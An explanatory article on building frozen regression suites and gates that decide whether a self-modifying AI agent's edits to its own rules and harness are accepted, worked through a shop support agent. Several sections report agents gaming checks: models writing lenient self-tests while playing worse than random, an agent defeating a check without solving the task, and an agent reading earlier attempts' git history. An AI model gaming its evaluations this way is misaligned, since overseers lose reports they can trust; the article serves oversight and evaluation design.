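# Frozen regression suites for self-modifying agents, and LLM judges as the metric when there are no labels

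## How an agent changes itself, and what a frozen suite is for

A self-modifying agent is an AI agent that edits the prompts, rules, memory or code that steer its own later behaviour. It consists of a large language model, whose weights (the numbers that training adjusts) usually stay fixed, and a *harness*, which is everything around the model that shapes what the agent does. The harness includes the standing instructions, the tools, the notes carried over between jobs, and the program that decides when to call the model again and when to stop. Nearly all of it is text or ordinary code, so a language model can rewrite it, and an operator can read and undo the change. But a change that fixes one failure can break work that used to succeed. To guard against this, the operator runs the old and new versions on a frozen regression suite before letting the new one take over. The suite is a fixed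 set of past tasks that the agent did not write and that the author of the change never sees.

The running example is a customer-support agent for an online shop. It reads a customer's message, looks up the order and the shop's policy, and can issue a refund, send a replacement, change an address or hand over to a person. It reads its own rule file at the start of every conversation and can add lines to it. The format is realistic. In *Agent Self-Improvement with Frozen Weights* (2026), a writer turns customer-service failures into short lessons of the form "WHEN situation THEN action", which go into a notes slot in the agent's instructions. The agent's true success rate, which a perfect check of every request would measure, is 70%. The shop can't observe this rate directly, but it has an archive of past requests, with the messages, the state of each order at the time, and what the agent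 did.

### One turn of the loop

A turn begins with the version now in use, the *incumbent*, handling a batch of tasks while the system records a trace of each one: the messages, the tool calls and the result. The failures then need sorting, because a single failed run is poor evidence. It mixes random slips, such as a tool that timed out once, with faults in the harness that will recur. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, warn that a system that reflects on one failure at a time accumulates rules against problems that never recur. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Harness*, therefore group failed runs before anyone proposes a repair. They put two failures in the same group only if the checker finally rejected the same thing, the agent's behaviour contributed to it in the same way, and the underlying habit was the same.

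Next a *proposer*, often the same model that does the tasks, writes an edit. In Self-Harness it receives the list of parts it may change, the grouped failures, records of passing behaviour that should be preserved, and summaries of earlier attempts. The edits that lasted are rather mundane. For one model, MiniMax M2.5, they included an instruction to create a first version of the required output file as early as possible, and a message, sent after 50 tool messages, telling the agent to stop repeating a failed approach. *Knowledge in the Harness, Reliability in the Weights* (2026) gives an example closer to the shop, in which an airline agent charged the wrong baggage fee. The proposer could see how the resulting database differed from the correct one and which documents the agent had loaded, but not the customer's scenario. It traced the error to a document the agent had never opened and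 proposed a rule about when to open it, without changing the policy text.

The edited version is now a *candidate*. A *gate*, which is a rule outside the agent's control, compares it with the incumbent and accepts or rejects it. The Self-Harness gate runs both versions on two groups of tasks, one whose traces the proposer was given and one that was kept from it entirely. It accepts the candidate only if the candidate passes more tasks than the incumbent in at least one group and no fewer in either. Accepted edits go into the next version, rejected ones stay in a log, and the next turn starts.

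The loop can also run inside a live deployment. In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026) let an agent write a rule after a failure and use it provisionally. When stored sessions are available, the system replays up to five. It keeps the rule only if a score on the triggering kind of failure rises by at least 0.05 (on a scale from 0 to 1) and no measured score in any replayed session drops by that much. The agent can write to its rule folder, but none of its tools can reach the evaluator, the gate or the stored sessions. This separation matters because agents that write their own tests can raise their validation score without improving the behaviour they deploy, as *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (2026) reports.

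### What these agents edit, and where the idea came from

Shah and Kathrotia sort the editable parts of a harness into four components. In the shop, context and state would cover the instructions, the rule file and any memory of earlier conversations. Agent control would cover the code that limits the number of turns or hands the conversation to a person. The action interface would be the tools, including the wrapper around the refund function. Verification and recovery could include a check that the refund went through before the agent closes the ticket. A few systems also change the weights. In *CARE*, Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026) describe a food-delivery support agent that retrains on its own failures, and it needs a gate for the same reasons.

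In 2003, before language models made self-modification practical, Jürgen Schmidhuber formalised the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself once it has proved that the rewrite will help. Such proofs aren't feasible for realistic systems, so later work uses tests instead. *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues, 2023) started with a short program that asks a language model to improve other programs, and ran it on its own code. Results improved over successive rounds with GPT-4 but got worse with GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a coding agent edited its own codebase for 80 iterations, with an archive of working variants to branch from. Its score on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, rose from 20% to 50%. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) changes only the prompts, which a model rewrites after reading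 traces of its own attempts. *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025), by a different Zhang, Hu and colleagues, turns the prompt into a playbook of separate entries that the system adds or amends a few at a time. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) evolves the procedure that writes such playbooks. Shah and Kathrotia place systems like Self-Harness, which also treat the running code around the model as editable, in a third generation, after hand-tuning and automatic prompt optimisation.

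### Why a repaired failure is not enough

A *regression* is a loss of performance on something the incumbent did successfully. The word comes from software, where a programmer who adds a requested feature may break something the request did not mention. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave coding agents chains of requests on one codebase, and most of the protected tests that broke covered features the agent itself had built for an earlier request.

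Suppose a customer of the shop reports a cracked vase. Policy allows an immediate refund, but the agent insists on getting the vase back first, and the request fails. The agent adds a rule: when a customer reports a problem with an item, refund without asking for a return. On a second run the vase request succeeds. To see what has happened to the rest of the work, split all requests into kinds. Let $w_g$ be the share of requests of kind $g$, $p_g$ the incumbent's success rate on them and $p'_g$ the candidate's. The change in true performance is

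$$\Delta = \sum_g w_g\,(p'_g - p_g).$$

Suppose damaged goods make up 4% of requests and the rule raises success on them from 25% to 75%, which adds 2 points (0.04 × 0.50) to the overall success rate. The rule also fires on wrong sizes and changes of mind, which make up another 10% of requests and for which the policy does require a return. Success on those falls from 90% to 60%, a loss of 3 points. The agent drops from 70% to 69% overall, even though the edit fixed the failure that prompted it. (These figures are invented, but not extreme.) Re-running the vase request tests only the effect on damaged goods, which is the effect most likely to look good because the proposer wrote the rule with that request in front of it. If the second group were 5% of requests, the same rule would raise overall success by half a point while still mishandling returns that used to go right, and the shop would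 have to decide whether to accept that.

Over-broad conditions like this occur in real systems. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) describes a learned rule that made an agent edit an existing calendar event instead of creating a new one. That helped with rescheduling, but the rule also fired when the user wanted a second event, a cancellation or only a changed reminder. Tayebati and colleagues found that over-broad conditions accounted for more than half of the proposals their replay test rejected.

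An edit can also do damage by leaving things out. Zhang and Hu designed their playbook in response to one such collapse, which they observed in an earlier memory method on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in everyday apps. At one step the agent's accumulated notes ran to 18,282 tokens (pieces of text about the size of a short word) and accuracy was 66.7%. The model then rewrote the notes in full and produced 122 tokens. Accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% that the agent managed with no notes at all. The content that disappears may be the content worth keeping, since a shop's rule file consists largely of things no model would guess. *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (2026) had models rewrite airline and retail service policies thirty times with no feedback, then put lost items back. Restoring the items that the model would not have written unprompted lifted GPT-5.6-Luna's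 pass rate to 48.2%, while restoring the other lost items left it at 23.2%.

The size of an edit is also a poor predictor of the harm it will do. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) planted three wrong rules in a small model's playbook. A rule to round results to the nearest ten lowered arithmetic scores from 80% to 27%, and a rule to write counts in words lowered counting scores from 90% to zero. The agent ignored the third rule. These effects would have been hard to predict from reading the playbook, which is the practical reason to run the candidate on a broad set of other work.

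### Three sets of tasks

The archive has to be split into three separate parts: that broad set, the tasks the proposer learns from, and the tasks the operator uses to measure how good the agent has really become.

| Set | Does the proposer see it? | Does the gate use it? | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development tasks | Yes, with results and traces | Sometimes, as a first screen | Finding failures and writing edits |
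| Frozen suite | No | Yes | Comparing candidate with incumbent |
| Audit set | No | No | Measuring true progress |

If the development tasks double as the frozen suite, the proposer can make changes that pass those tasks without improving the agent more generally. The support agent might add a line about one particular order number, which gets that order through the gate but doesn't help future customers. Real cases are less crude. Shah and Kathrotia cite an experiment in which unrestricted search reached the highest score on its development tasks, gained almost nothing on other benchmarks, and more than doubled the number of tokens the agent used per task.

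Using the frozen suite as the audit set is a more common mistake, and a more understandable one, because the proposer has seen none of the tasks and the score therefore looks clean. But the gate has used that score to choose the version, and a version chosen for its score was probably somewhat lucky on those tasks. This effect grows as the same suite is used to judge more changes. Self-Harness reports that all nine final harnesses improved on the held-out tasks, but the gate had used those same tasks to reject every edit that lowered the score, so improvement was largely built into the procedure. The size of the gains was not, and it varied widely. On AppWorld, the held-out pass rate of the model GLM-5 rose from 41.1% to 77.8%, far more than luck in selection could plausibly produce. On SWE-bench, the same model's rate rose from 48.5% to 50.0% over 33 held-out tasks with two attempts each,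 which is one extra success in 66 attempts. A separate audit set would have distinguished the two cases directly.

People usually merge development and audit tasks by accident. Someone trying to find out why the audit score has stalled pastes a few failed audit requests into the proposer's context, and from then on the audit set contains tasks the agent has studied. Tayebati and colleagues merged the two openly, running each benchmark as one continuous stream and using the same tasks to develop the rules and compute the reported scores. They acknowledge that this measures how the agent adapts as it works and doesn't show how well the rules would transfer to new tasks.

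GEPA already keeps all three apart. It splits its training data into tasks whose traces the model reads and tasks used only to choose among prompts, then measures the chosen prompt on a separate test set.

### What a score can rest on

To compare two versions of an agent on a task, each output has to be judged. The most reliable way is an *outcome check*, a program that inspects the state of the world after the agent has finished. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, from Anthropic, gives the example of a flight-booking agent that says it has booked a flight. The outcome is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database. Such checks can cover much of support work. A banking benchmark in *Learning on the Job* (2026) scores 96 of its 97 conversations with a deterministic program. However, outcome checks test only what their author thought of. On one flight-booking task that Anthropic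 mentions, its model Opus 4.5 failed the check because it found a loophole in the policy that served the customer better than the expected answer.

A person can read the conversation and decide instead, but that costs money and takes days. People also disagree, and Anthropic advises using only tasks on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict. A *label* is any verdict that the shop treats as correct, whether it comes from a person or a reliable outcome check.

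An *LLM judge* is a language model that grades an output or chooses between two. It can read every conversation in the archive and assess tone or clarity, which no database records. It also makes mistakes, some of them systematic, so its verdicts are not labels. Tayebati and colleagues' gate therefore uses a direct outcome check where the deployment has one, and falls back on judged scores only when that check abstains.

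One request often needs more than one kind of check. For a refund to a frustrated customer, Anthropic sketches one program to confirm that the refund went through and the ticket is closed, another to confirm that the agent verified the customer's identity and stayed under a $100 limit, and a judge to assess whether the agent showed empathy and explained the resolution.

The kinds of score can also differ on how much an agent has improved. Jiang and colleagues note that no verifier can certify a whole support conversation as correct, so they combine two measures. They run simulated cases, where the executed state shows whether a refund took place, and they have an outside model inspect the transcripts, with its findings then reviewed. After initial training on old logs, their model completed many more simulated cases than the untrained one, but inspection found more confirmed failures. Over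 five later rounds, simulated accuracy rose only from 93.0% to 94.1%, while the rate of bad cases on inspection fell from 6.42% to 1.97%. A team with only the simulator would have concluded that those five rounds achieved very little. The shop faces the same choice of measures when it opens its archive. Refunds and address changes are recorded in the database, but a complaint about a rude courier may not be, and a suite that kept only the checkable requests would not test how the agent handles the rest.

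## Building the suite: which past tasks, who writes them, and what the agent may see

Suppose the shop's archive holds 40,000 requests from the past year and the budget allows a frozen suite of 150. Before drawing them, the shop should divide the archive into its three parts, keeping related requests together. A customer who writes three times about one parcel has produced three tasks with the same solution. If one becomes a development task and another goes into the suite, the proposer has in effect seen a suite task. Splitting by customer prevents this, but popular questions will still appear in both the development tasks and the suite. *AskALCF* (Jiang, Keceli and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1,229 sessions with a support assistant at a US supercomputing centre contained only 927 distinct opening questions, one of which opened 33 sessions. Such overlap does little harm when the question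 is common, because an agent that has learnt to answer it will help future customers too, but it does harm when the shared solution is specific to one case.

### Choosing the tasks

Random sampling is the natural starting point. A random suite has roughly the same mix as the archive, so its pass rate estimates the success rate on all archived requests without any adjustment. Its weakness is coverage. If a behaviour matters in a share $q$ of requests, the chance that $n$ randomly drawn tasks include no example of it is

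$$(1-q)^n.$$

Refunds on gift orders have to go to the buyer, even if the recipient is the one complaining. If gift orders make up 2% of requests, a randomly sampled 50-task suite contains none with probability $0.98^{50} \approx 0.36$, and a 150-task suite with probability $0.98^{150} \approx 0.05$. An edit that broke gift refunds completely would therefore go undetected in more than a third of 50-task suites. For a behaviour found in 0.5% of requests, even 150-task suites miss it 47% of the time. Reducing the chance of missing a behaviour to 5% takes about $3/q$ tasks, where $q$ is the share of requests that involve it, so a behaviour found in 0.5% of requests needs about 600.

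A shop has many such behaviours. If ten of them each appear in 2% of requests, a random 50-task suite has no example of between three and four of them on average. Even when the suite includes an example, it may not catch a fault. A random 150-task suite contains about three gift orders, so an edit that cuts success on them from 90% to 60% causes about one more failure on average, which is hard to tell from ordinary variation.

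Anthropic advises teams to start with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures. That makes sense early in development, when each change has a large effect. It is too few for a gate that has to protect rare behaviours in a mature agent, and Anthropic says mature agents may need larger and harder sets. The shop can do better than adding random tasks.

| How to choose | What it gives | What it misses |
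|---|---|---|
| At random | An unadjusted estimate of overall success | Rare behaviours, unless the suite is large |
| A set number from each type of task | Guaranteed examples of every known type | Types nobody has listed |
| Past failures, now fixed | Protection for repairs already made | Work that has never yet failed |
| High-cost cases | Warning of rare, expensive mistakes | Ordinary work |

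If the suite samples tasks by type, its overall score should weight each type's pass rate by that type's share of real requests. The careless refund rule from the last section gained 50 points on damaged goods (4% of requests) but lost 30 on returns (10%), lowering the agent's overall pass rate by 1 point. Now suppose the suite holds 15 tasks of each type among its 150. On average, the candidate gains 7.5 tasks on damaged goods and loses 4.5 on returns, so an unweighted count shows a 2-point improvement and the gate would promote a harmful edit. Damaged goods are overrepresented, at 10% of the suite but 4% of real requests. Weighting the pass rates shows the 1-point loss.

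Past failures are the traditional source for a regression suite. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a compact frozen set of core workflows and previously observed failures, to run whenever the model, the prompts, the retrieval ranking or a large part of the document collection changes. Anthropic separates *capability* suites, which start with a low pass rate and give a team something to improve, from *regression* suites, which should pass nearly 100% of the time. Tasks can move from the first kind to the second once the agent handles them well. A gate that compares two versions needs some of each, because a task the incumbent always passes can reveal a regression but never an improvement. A random sample provides this mix. With the shop's agent at 70%, it will pass about 105 of 150 random tasks and fail about 45.

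Choosing tasks because they have just been fixed also inflates the agent's recorded pass rate. Suppose 30 repaired tasks each now succeed 80% of the time, and each enters the suite after one successful run, so the record shows 30 passes out of 30. The next time the same agent attempts them, it will pass about 24, and a gate that compares against the old record will report about six regressions that never happened. In their repair experiments, Jiang and Keceli's team avoided this by comparing the repaired system with a fresh run of the unchanged system, rather than with the run they had used to select the cases. The shop should likewise rerun the incumbent after choosing the tasks.

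A suite made of failures also tends to favor one kind of behavior. Anthropic ran into this when testing whether its chatbot searched the web at the right times. Questions that all need a search would reward a model that searches for almost everything, so the team added questions the model should answer from its own knowledge. For the vase, the shop should pair the damaged-goods task with a similar request where policy requires a return.

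Even a large AI company's suite can have gaps. On 16 April 2026 Anthropic added a system-prompt instruction to make its coding agent, Claude Code, less wordy. Combined with other prompt changes, the instruction hurt coding quality, and the company withdrew it four days later. This was one of three faults behind a series of user complaints, and Anthropic writes that neither internal use nor its evaluations reproduced the problems at first. InfoQ (2026) reports that the suite was too narrow to detect a 3% drop in quality, and that the company will now run broader suites on each model for every system-prompt change. A suite also needs enough tasks to detect a drop that small, since 3% of 150 tasks is only four or five tasks.

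A reasonable compromise for the shop is to draw 90 tasks at random, use the other 60 to bring every known type up to at least five examples, and then add repaired failures and high-cost cases. The last two groups should stay out of the weighted estimate because the shop did not draw them at random. A wrongly approved refund of several thousand pounds should go on a separate list with its own limit, so that a hundred correct address changes can't outweigh it.

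### Recording where each task began

The shop can't just send an old request to the new agent, because the parcel has since arrived, the refund has gone through and the return period has closed. *Chronicle* (2026) lists this among the main obstacles to testing agents on past incidents, since the agents' tools read outside information that has changed. For each task, the shop therefore has to save the order and account records, the policy text and the state of the conversation as they were at the time, along with the date to give the agent as the current date. The state of the conversation is easy to forget, but InfoQ reports that another of the Claude Code faults appeared only in stale sessions. It also reports that staff missed the problems partly because they were using different builds from the public.

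One way to recreate that state is to play back recorded answers. *Regimes* (Nakajima, 2026) describes an improvement loop that keeps every event in an append-only log and caches each response from the model and the tools, so a recorded run can replay exactly without new model calls. This is excellent for auditing a past decision but less useful for testing a changed agent, because if the candidate looks up an order that the incumbent never opened, the recording contains no answer.

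*Chronicle* offers a partial solution called cut-point replay. The developer chooses the steps where new code should run, and the system serves everything else from the record and checks how many times the agent calls each recorded step. On six recorded failures, these tests flagged every unrepaired incident and accepted both the repair and harmless edits. Six is a small sample, and the method suits a single known incident better than a broad suite. The alternative is a working copy of the shop's systems, with the saved records loaded into a test database and a refund tool that writes only to that database. This takes more work to build, but the candidate can make any lookup.

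The suite also has to simulate customers, since their original replies answered the old agent's questions. Anthropic notes that tests of conversational agents often use a second language model to play the customer. That model's instructions and version then become part of the task, because a more patient simulated customer could make any candidate look better.

Each attempt should begin from a clean copy. In some internal tests, Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage by reading the git history (the log of past code changes) from earlier attempts. A self-modifying agent can also save what it learns from reading the suite tasks as it attempts them. If it fails the vase task and writes a lesson about vases in its rule file, information from the suite has leaked into the agent. The gate should run both versions in disposable copies and discard anything they write to memory.

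Some tasks can't be fully replayed. A complaint about a courier, for example, may depend on a phone call or on a partner company's system that the shop can't copy. The shop can replay the conversation as far as its records allow and test only the agent's next action, such as whether it hands the complaint to the right person. Otherwise it should leave the task out and keep count of the tasks it excludes. If 12% of requests can't be replayed, a 25-point drop in success on them lowers overall success by 3 points without changing the suite score. To catch such a drop, the shop has to roll out changes gradually and monitor them closely.

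### Deciding what counts as a pass

The archive records what the old agent did, which is a poor guide to what it should have done. If the agent had a 70% success rate, three in ten recorded outcomes are wrong, and a test that requires the recorded outcome would fail a candidate for correcting them. Status fields are also unreliable. Among 2,211 ticket threads at the supercomputing centre, Jiang and colleagues found that 18% of those marked complete had not been resolved, while 319 resolved threads were never marked complete.

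Someone therefore has to write a criterion for each task. For the vase, it might be that exactly one refund for the full price exists, that it went to the original card, and that the agent didn't ask for the vase back. (Requests with nothing to check in a database need the methods of later sections.) Anthropic recommends also storing a reference solution, a known output that passes all the checks, which shows that the task is possible and the checks work. Without that step, errors in the suite can lower an agent's score. Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing scientific results. A researcher then found ambiguous instructions, tasks nobody could reproduce exactly, and a grader that rejected 96.12 because it required 96.124991. After repairs, and with a less restrictive harness, the model scored 95%.

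Practitioners disagree about whether a criterion should cover the steps an agent takes. Anthropic prefers to grade the result, because agents often find valid routes that the test's author did not anticipate. *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* (Mullen and Gunderman, 2026), by two Google engineers, favours small tests of observable actions, such as whether the agent consulted a live source before reporting the weather. Such tests show more clearly what went wrong, but the paper advises against testing for fixed sequences in complex tasks. In the shop, it is useful to distinguish steps that matter in their own right from those that do not. An agent that sends a refund without checking the customer's identity has made a mistake even if the customer turns out to be genuine, but the order in which it opened two policy pages does not matter.

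Support staff and the people who own the returns policy are the best authors, since they know what a correct resolution looks like. A language model can help with drafts. For their repair experiments, Jiang and colleagues had an agent draft reference answers using only sources it had opened, and a person then accepted, edited or rejected each one. They took the questions from real traffic, reasoning that questions generated from a document collection tend to ask about what the documents already cover. This is a strong reason for the shop to use its archive instead of invented requests.

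### Tasks that pass one day and fail the next

Before admitting a task, the shop should run the incumbent on it several times. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) compares agent tests to "flaky" software tests, which can pass and then fail with no change to the system. Lowering the model's temperature, which controls randomness, doesn't reliably prevent this. In AskALCF, the gateway to the model ignored a request for temperature zero. Two otherwise identical runs produced different search queries for all 78 questions, which changed the system's diagnosis in 16% of cases.

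*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests limits for such variation: a test that passes 85–95% of the time is acceptable, and one that passes 40–60% of the time needs redesigning. A few runs can't separate the two groups well. A task with a true pass rate of 50% will pass three times in a row one time in eight, and a task with a true rate of 90% will fail at least once in three runs 27% of the time. Ten runs separate them much better, because the first task will pass nine or more times only about 1% of the time, and the second will pass six or fewer times about as rarely. For 150 tasks that means 1,500 runs, but the shop needs them only when it builds the suite.

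How to handle a task that passes only some of the time depends on the cause. If the test database sometimes times out, or if two reasonable people would disagree about the answer, the shop should repair or remove the task. But if the agent simply handles a request correctly half the time, customers experience that instability too, so the task should stay. The shop should run it several times, and the gate should use the average. Removing every such task would leave only tasks the agent almost always or almost never passes, and edits probably have the most influence on the borderline ones. By contrast, Anthropic treats a task that never passes over many attempts as most likely broken.

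Another AskALCF result suggests that removing unstable cases wouldn't work anyway. The team edited a prompt without changing its meaning and ran the system twice. Nine of 171 diagnoses changed in the first run and 11 in the second, but only two changed in both. Deleting the nine unstable cases after the first run would still have left nine changes in the second.

### Why the agent should not write the tests

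An agent could save the shop much of this work by writing its own tests. In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, Guo, Cao and colleagues had seven language models write programs to play five Atari games. Over ten rounds, each model revised both its program and the tests it used to judge that program. The researchers separately measured how well the final program played under conditions the model couldn't see, such as a controller that sometimes repeated the previous action.

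By the end, the models had scored themselves at least 0.70 out of 1 in all 35 combinations of model and game, yet 15 of the 35 programs played worse than random button-pressing. Six of those were in Pong, where they were only slightly worse because random play scores −20.7 and the minimum is −21, but none of the six had learnt anything useful. GPT-5.5 gave itself a perfect score in every game while losing every point in Pong and scoring zero in Seaquest. Some models never found a working strategy, while others found one and then overwrote it, and their tests changed to match the new program's mistakes.

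Nobody needs to suspect the models of cheating. An agent that misunderstands the returns policy will write the same misunderstanding into its rule and into its test, and the test will pass. Guo and colleagues also give a general limit. Let $\alpha$ be the chance that a gate rejects a harmless candidate and $\beta$ the chance that it accepts a harmful one. Then

$$\alpha + \beta \ge 1 - \mathrm{TV},$$

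where TV, the total variation distance, measures how differently the evidence turns out in the two cases, from 0 (no difference) to 1 (always distinguishable). If the agent's tests give almost the same results for good and bad edits, with TV = 0.1, a gate that wrongly rejects 10% of harmless edits must accept at least 80% of harmful ones. No cleverer reading of those results can help. The same limit applies to a frozen suite, which is useful only if harmful edits actually change its results.

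Rules about the agent's own tests did not solve the problem. The researchers tried allowing only changes that made the tests stricter, and requiring each candidate to beat a trivial baseline. In the game Breakout, each rule left four of six models playing worse at the end than they did with no protection. The researchers then added a fixed hidden test that compared each candidate with the incumbent, and they kept the incumbent if the candidate clearly lost. With this test, all six models did better than with no protection. Gemini-3-Flash, for example, averaged 30.0 points instead of 7.9. However, each average comes from only three runs, and some ranges are wide.

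The case for an external test is somewhat weaker than these figures suggest. In a smaller comparison that gave four models the same number of attempts, final scores averaged 7.7 with no protection and 15.4 with the hidden test. A gate that used the agent's own tests and restored the old version after a rejection reached 13.9, so about four-fifths of the gain came from having any gate that could keep the old version. The hidden test could also be wrong. In one run it accepted a change that raised the score on that test from 12.7 to 14.2 while true performance fell from 17.6 to 13.8, and it then rejected all 19 later candidates. Atari is also very different from customer support, where a written policy gives the agent more guidance. Still, the experiment shows that an agent's high marks on its own tests are weak evidence of good work.

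If a proposer could predict what its edit might break, the shop could test only that. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested such predictions in *Agentic Harness Engineering*. Their system rewrote a coding agent's harness, using GPT-5.4 and 89 command-line tasks. For each edit, it had to name the tasks it expected to fix and those it might break. They compared these lists with the next round's results and averaged over nine rounds.

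| Prediction | Precision: share of named tasks that did change | Recall: share of changed tasks it had named |
|---|---|---|
| Fixes | 33.7% (random guessing: 6.5%) | 51.4% (10.6%) |
| Regressions | 11.8% (5.6%) | 11.1% (5.4%) |

The system predicted about half of its fixes but only one in nine regressions, although it had full reports on every task. Some of those regressions were presumably unpredictable chance failures, but chance also affects fixes, which the system predicted far better. The difference probably arises because the system wrote each edit to fix particular failures and had no comparable reason to consider the other tasks. If the shop ran only the tasks its proposer considered at risk, it would miss most of the regressions.

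In conventional software, developers can also narrow the list by tracing which tests run the changed code. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) points out that you can't tell from a change to an agent which questions it affects. It instead uses past results and a partial run to estimate the full score. It measured how accurate the estimates were, but not how many regressions they missed. Until someone measures that, the safe course is to run the whole suite for every candidate.

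### Keeping the suite fixed and out of reach

Once the tasks are ready, the shop should give the suite a version number and compute a *hash*, a short fingerprint that changes if the files change. The version should cover the requests, the saved records, the criteria and the simulated customer. The gate checks the hash before each comparison, so nobody can alter a task unnoticed between the incumbent's run and the candidate's.

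Both write access and read access to the evaluation can let an agent cheat. Lin and colleagues let their system edit only the harness, and made the verifier, the run records and the model settings read-only, which prevented shortcuts such as switching off the verifier or substituting a stronger model. In the Darwin Gödel Machine experiments, Zhang and colleagues saw an agent raise its score by defeating a check without solving the underlying problem, and this happened more often when the agent could see the checking code. The shop should therefore keep the suite on a system for which neither the agent nor the proposer has credentials.

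An edit can improve accuracy much more on seen tasks than on unseen ones. In one of Nakajima's runs, on questions about long chat histories, an edit raised accuracy by 18 percentage points on the examples used to develop it but by only 4 points on held-out ones. *AgentDevel* (2026) lists every regression, meaning a task that passed before an edit and fails after it, but only among the training tasks, so damage to other work can go unnoticed.

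An agent can also learn about a hidden test from its scores. Guo and colleagues ran a version of their hidden test that gave the agent its numerical score after each rejection. With five of six models, the agent ended up with a worse program than when it was told only "accept" or "reject", and with the sixth there was no difference. One model's average fell from 35.1 to 12.7, though its results varied greatly between runs. The shop's gate should therefore return only "accept" or "reject" to the proposer. Anyone who wants to know why a candidate failed can investigate similar cases among the development tasks.

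AskALCF applies these precautions to a real support service. The part being revised is a diagnostic system that reads a poor answer and decides whether the cause was missing documentation, failed retrieval, the prompt, the model or a broken tool. The team had already developed it on 97 conversation turns that one author had reviewed, so they collected a new reference set from different sessions. Three scientists labelled the turns and a fourth settled disagreements. The system checks a hash of the resulting 150 labelled turns before every evaluation. The team split the turns by session into 98 for developing changes and 52 held out, so no conversation appears in both sets.

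People proposed each change and named in advance which cases should improve and which should stay the same. They accepted three of the twelve proposals. Agreement with the experts rose from 108 to 123 of the 150 turns, and from 35 to 40 of the 52 held-out turns. The held-out gain of five turns is encouraging but small, since a meaningless edit would alter about three diagnoses in a set that size. About two-thirds of the turns had only one expert's label. The team also withdrew a revision after "evaluation agreement" fell from 72% to 66%. If that figure came from the held-out turns, they influenced the decision and were not fully held out. All of these tests were offline, so the result supports the team's method of building its reference more than it supports unattended self-modification.

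### When the expected answer becomes wrong

A frozen task can become incorrect when the policy behind it changes. Suppose the shop shortens its return period from 30 days to 14. The expected answer for a task about a parcel returned after 20 days is still a refund, so a candidate that has learnt the new policy will fail it. Saving the old policy with the task helps only if the agent looks the policy up each time. A self-modifying agent may have written "14 days" into its own rule file, in which case it will refuse the refund and fail the test, even though refusing is correct for current customers.

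The shop should search the suite for affected tasks whenever a policy, price or tool changes, and then either correct or retire them. A policy owner should make that decision, since a proposer allowed to declare tasks outdated could remove whatever it fails. The corrected suite gets a new version number and hash, and the incumbent runs on it again before any candidate does. Scores from the two versions are comparable only on the tasks they share. (Replacing tasks because the gate has used them too often is a separate problem.)

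Staff also find wrong answers in the suite when they investigate a rejection, and this can introduce a bias. If they examine only the tasks that a promising candidate failed, every correction will favour that candidate, and errors that made it look better than it was will stay in the suite. A fairer review covers all the tasks on which the two versions differed, whichever did better, and hides from the reviewer which version produced each output.

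## Deciding whether a change passes

The gate runs the incumbent and the candidate on all 150 tasks and combines the 300 results into one decision. It can make a false promotion, which puts a useless or harmful edit into service, or a false rejection, which discards a real repair. On a suite of this size, every simple rule makes at least one of these mistakes fairly often, so the shop should calculate the error rates before it picks a rule. The calculation is simplest when the shop has not already used the suite to choose earlier versions, since reuse adds errors of its own, and when the verdicts are correct, which an LLM judge can't guarantee.

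### Wins, losses and ties

Suppose the shop's results look like this:

| | Candidate passes | Candidate fails |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent passes | 98 | 7 |
| Incumbent fails | 9 | 36 |

The incumbent passes 105 tasks and the candidate 107. The 98 tasks that both pass and the 36 that both fail add the same amount to each total, so they can't favour either version. All the evidence about which is better lies in the 16 *discordant* tasks, where one version passes and the other fails. Let $W$ be the number of these the candidate wins and $L$ the number it loses. The measured difference over $n$ tasks is

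$$d = \frac{W-L}{n},$$

which here is 2/150, or 1.3 points. If the edit had no effect, each discordant task would be a coin toss, and 16 tosses give nine or more heads 40% of the time. The result is therefore very weak evidence of improvement.

The most common rule in practice is greedy acceptance, which accepts any candidate whose score goes up. A useless edit with six discordant tasks passes this rule if it wins four, five or six of them, which happens (15 + 6 + 1)/64, or 34%, of the time.

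Running both versions on the same tasks at least prevents one from scoring higher because it drew easier tasks. If each version had its own random sample of 150 tasks, the difference would have a standard error (the typical size of its chance variation) of 5.3 points at a 70% success rate. If both ran the same 150 tasks and 11% were discordant, meaning that one version passed and the other failed, the standard error would be 2.7 points. Separate samples would have to be almost four times as large to be equally precise.

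Sometimes the randomness can be paired too. Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents*, let a model edit its own weights between batches of simulated household tasks. They gave the edited and unedited versions the same random seeds, so paired episodes start identical and diverge only once the edit changes a reply. This requires control over how the model samples text, and the hosted models that Tayebati and colleagues used did not even expose the temperature setting.

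### No passing task may fail

The strictest rule accepts a candidate only if $L = 0$. It comes from conventional software, where a test that passed yesterday and fails today almost certainly means that something broke. Agents' results are less repeatable. If the incumbent passed 100 tasks and would repeat each pass with probability 0.98, it would repeat all of them with probability $0.98^{100} \approx 0.13$. The rule would therefore reject an unchanged agent about 87% of the time.

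The rule becomes more usable if the gate runs the candidate three times on each task and counts a task as broken only when at least two runs fail. A task with a 98% success rate then counts as broken about 0.12% of the time, so the unchanged agent fails the rule only 11% of the time. This takes three times as many runs and makes the gate slightly less sensitive. A task whose success rate has fallen to 70% counts as broken 22% of the time, compared with 30% for a single run. The rule is reasonable for the separate list of high-cost cases, where the shop would rather investigate some false alarms than miss a broken task.

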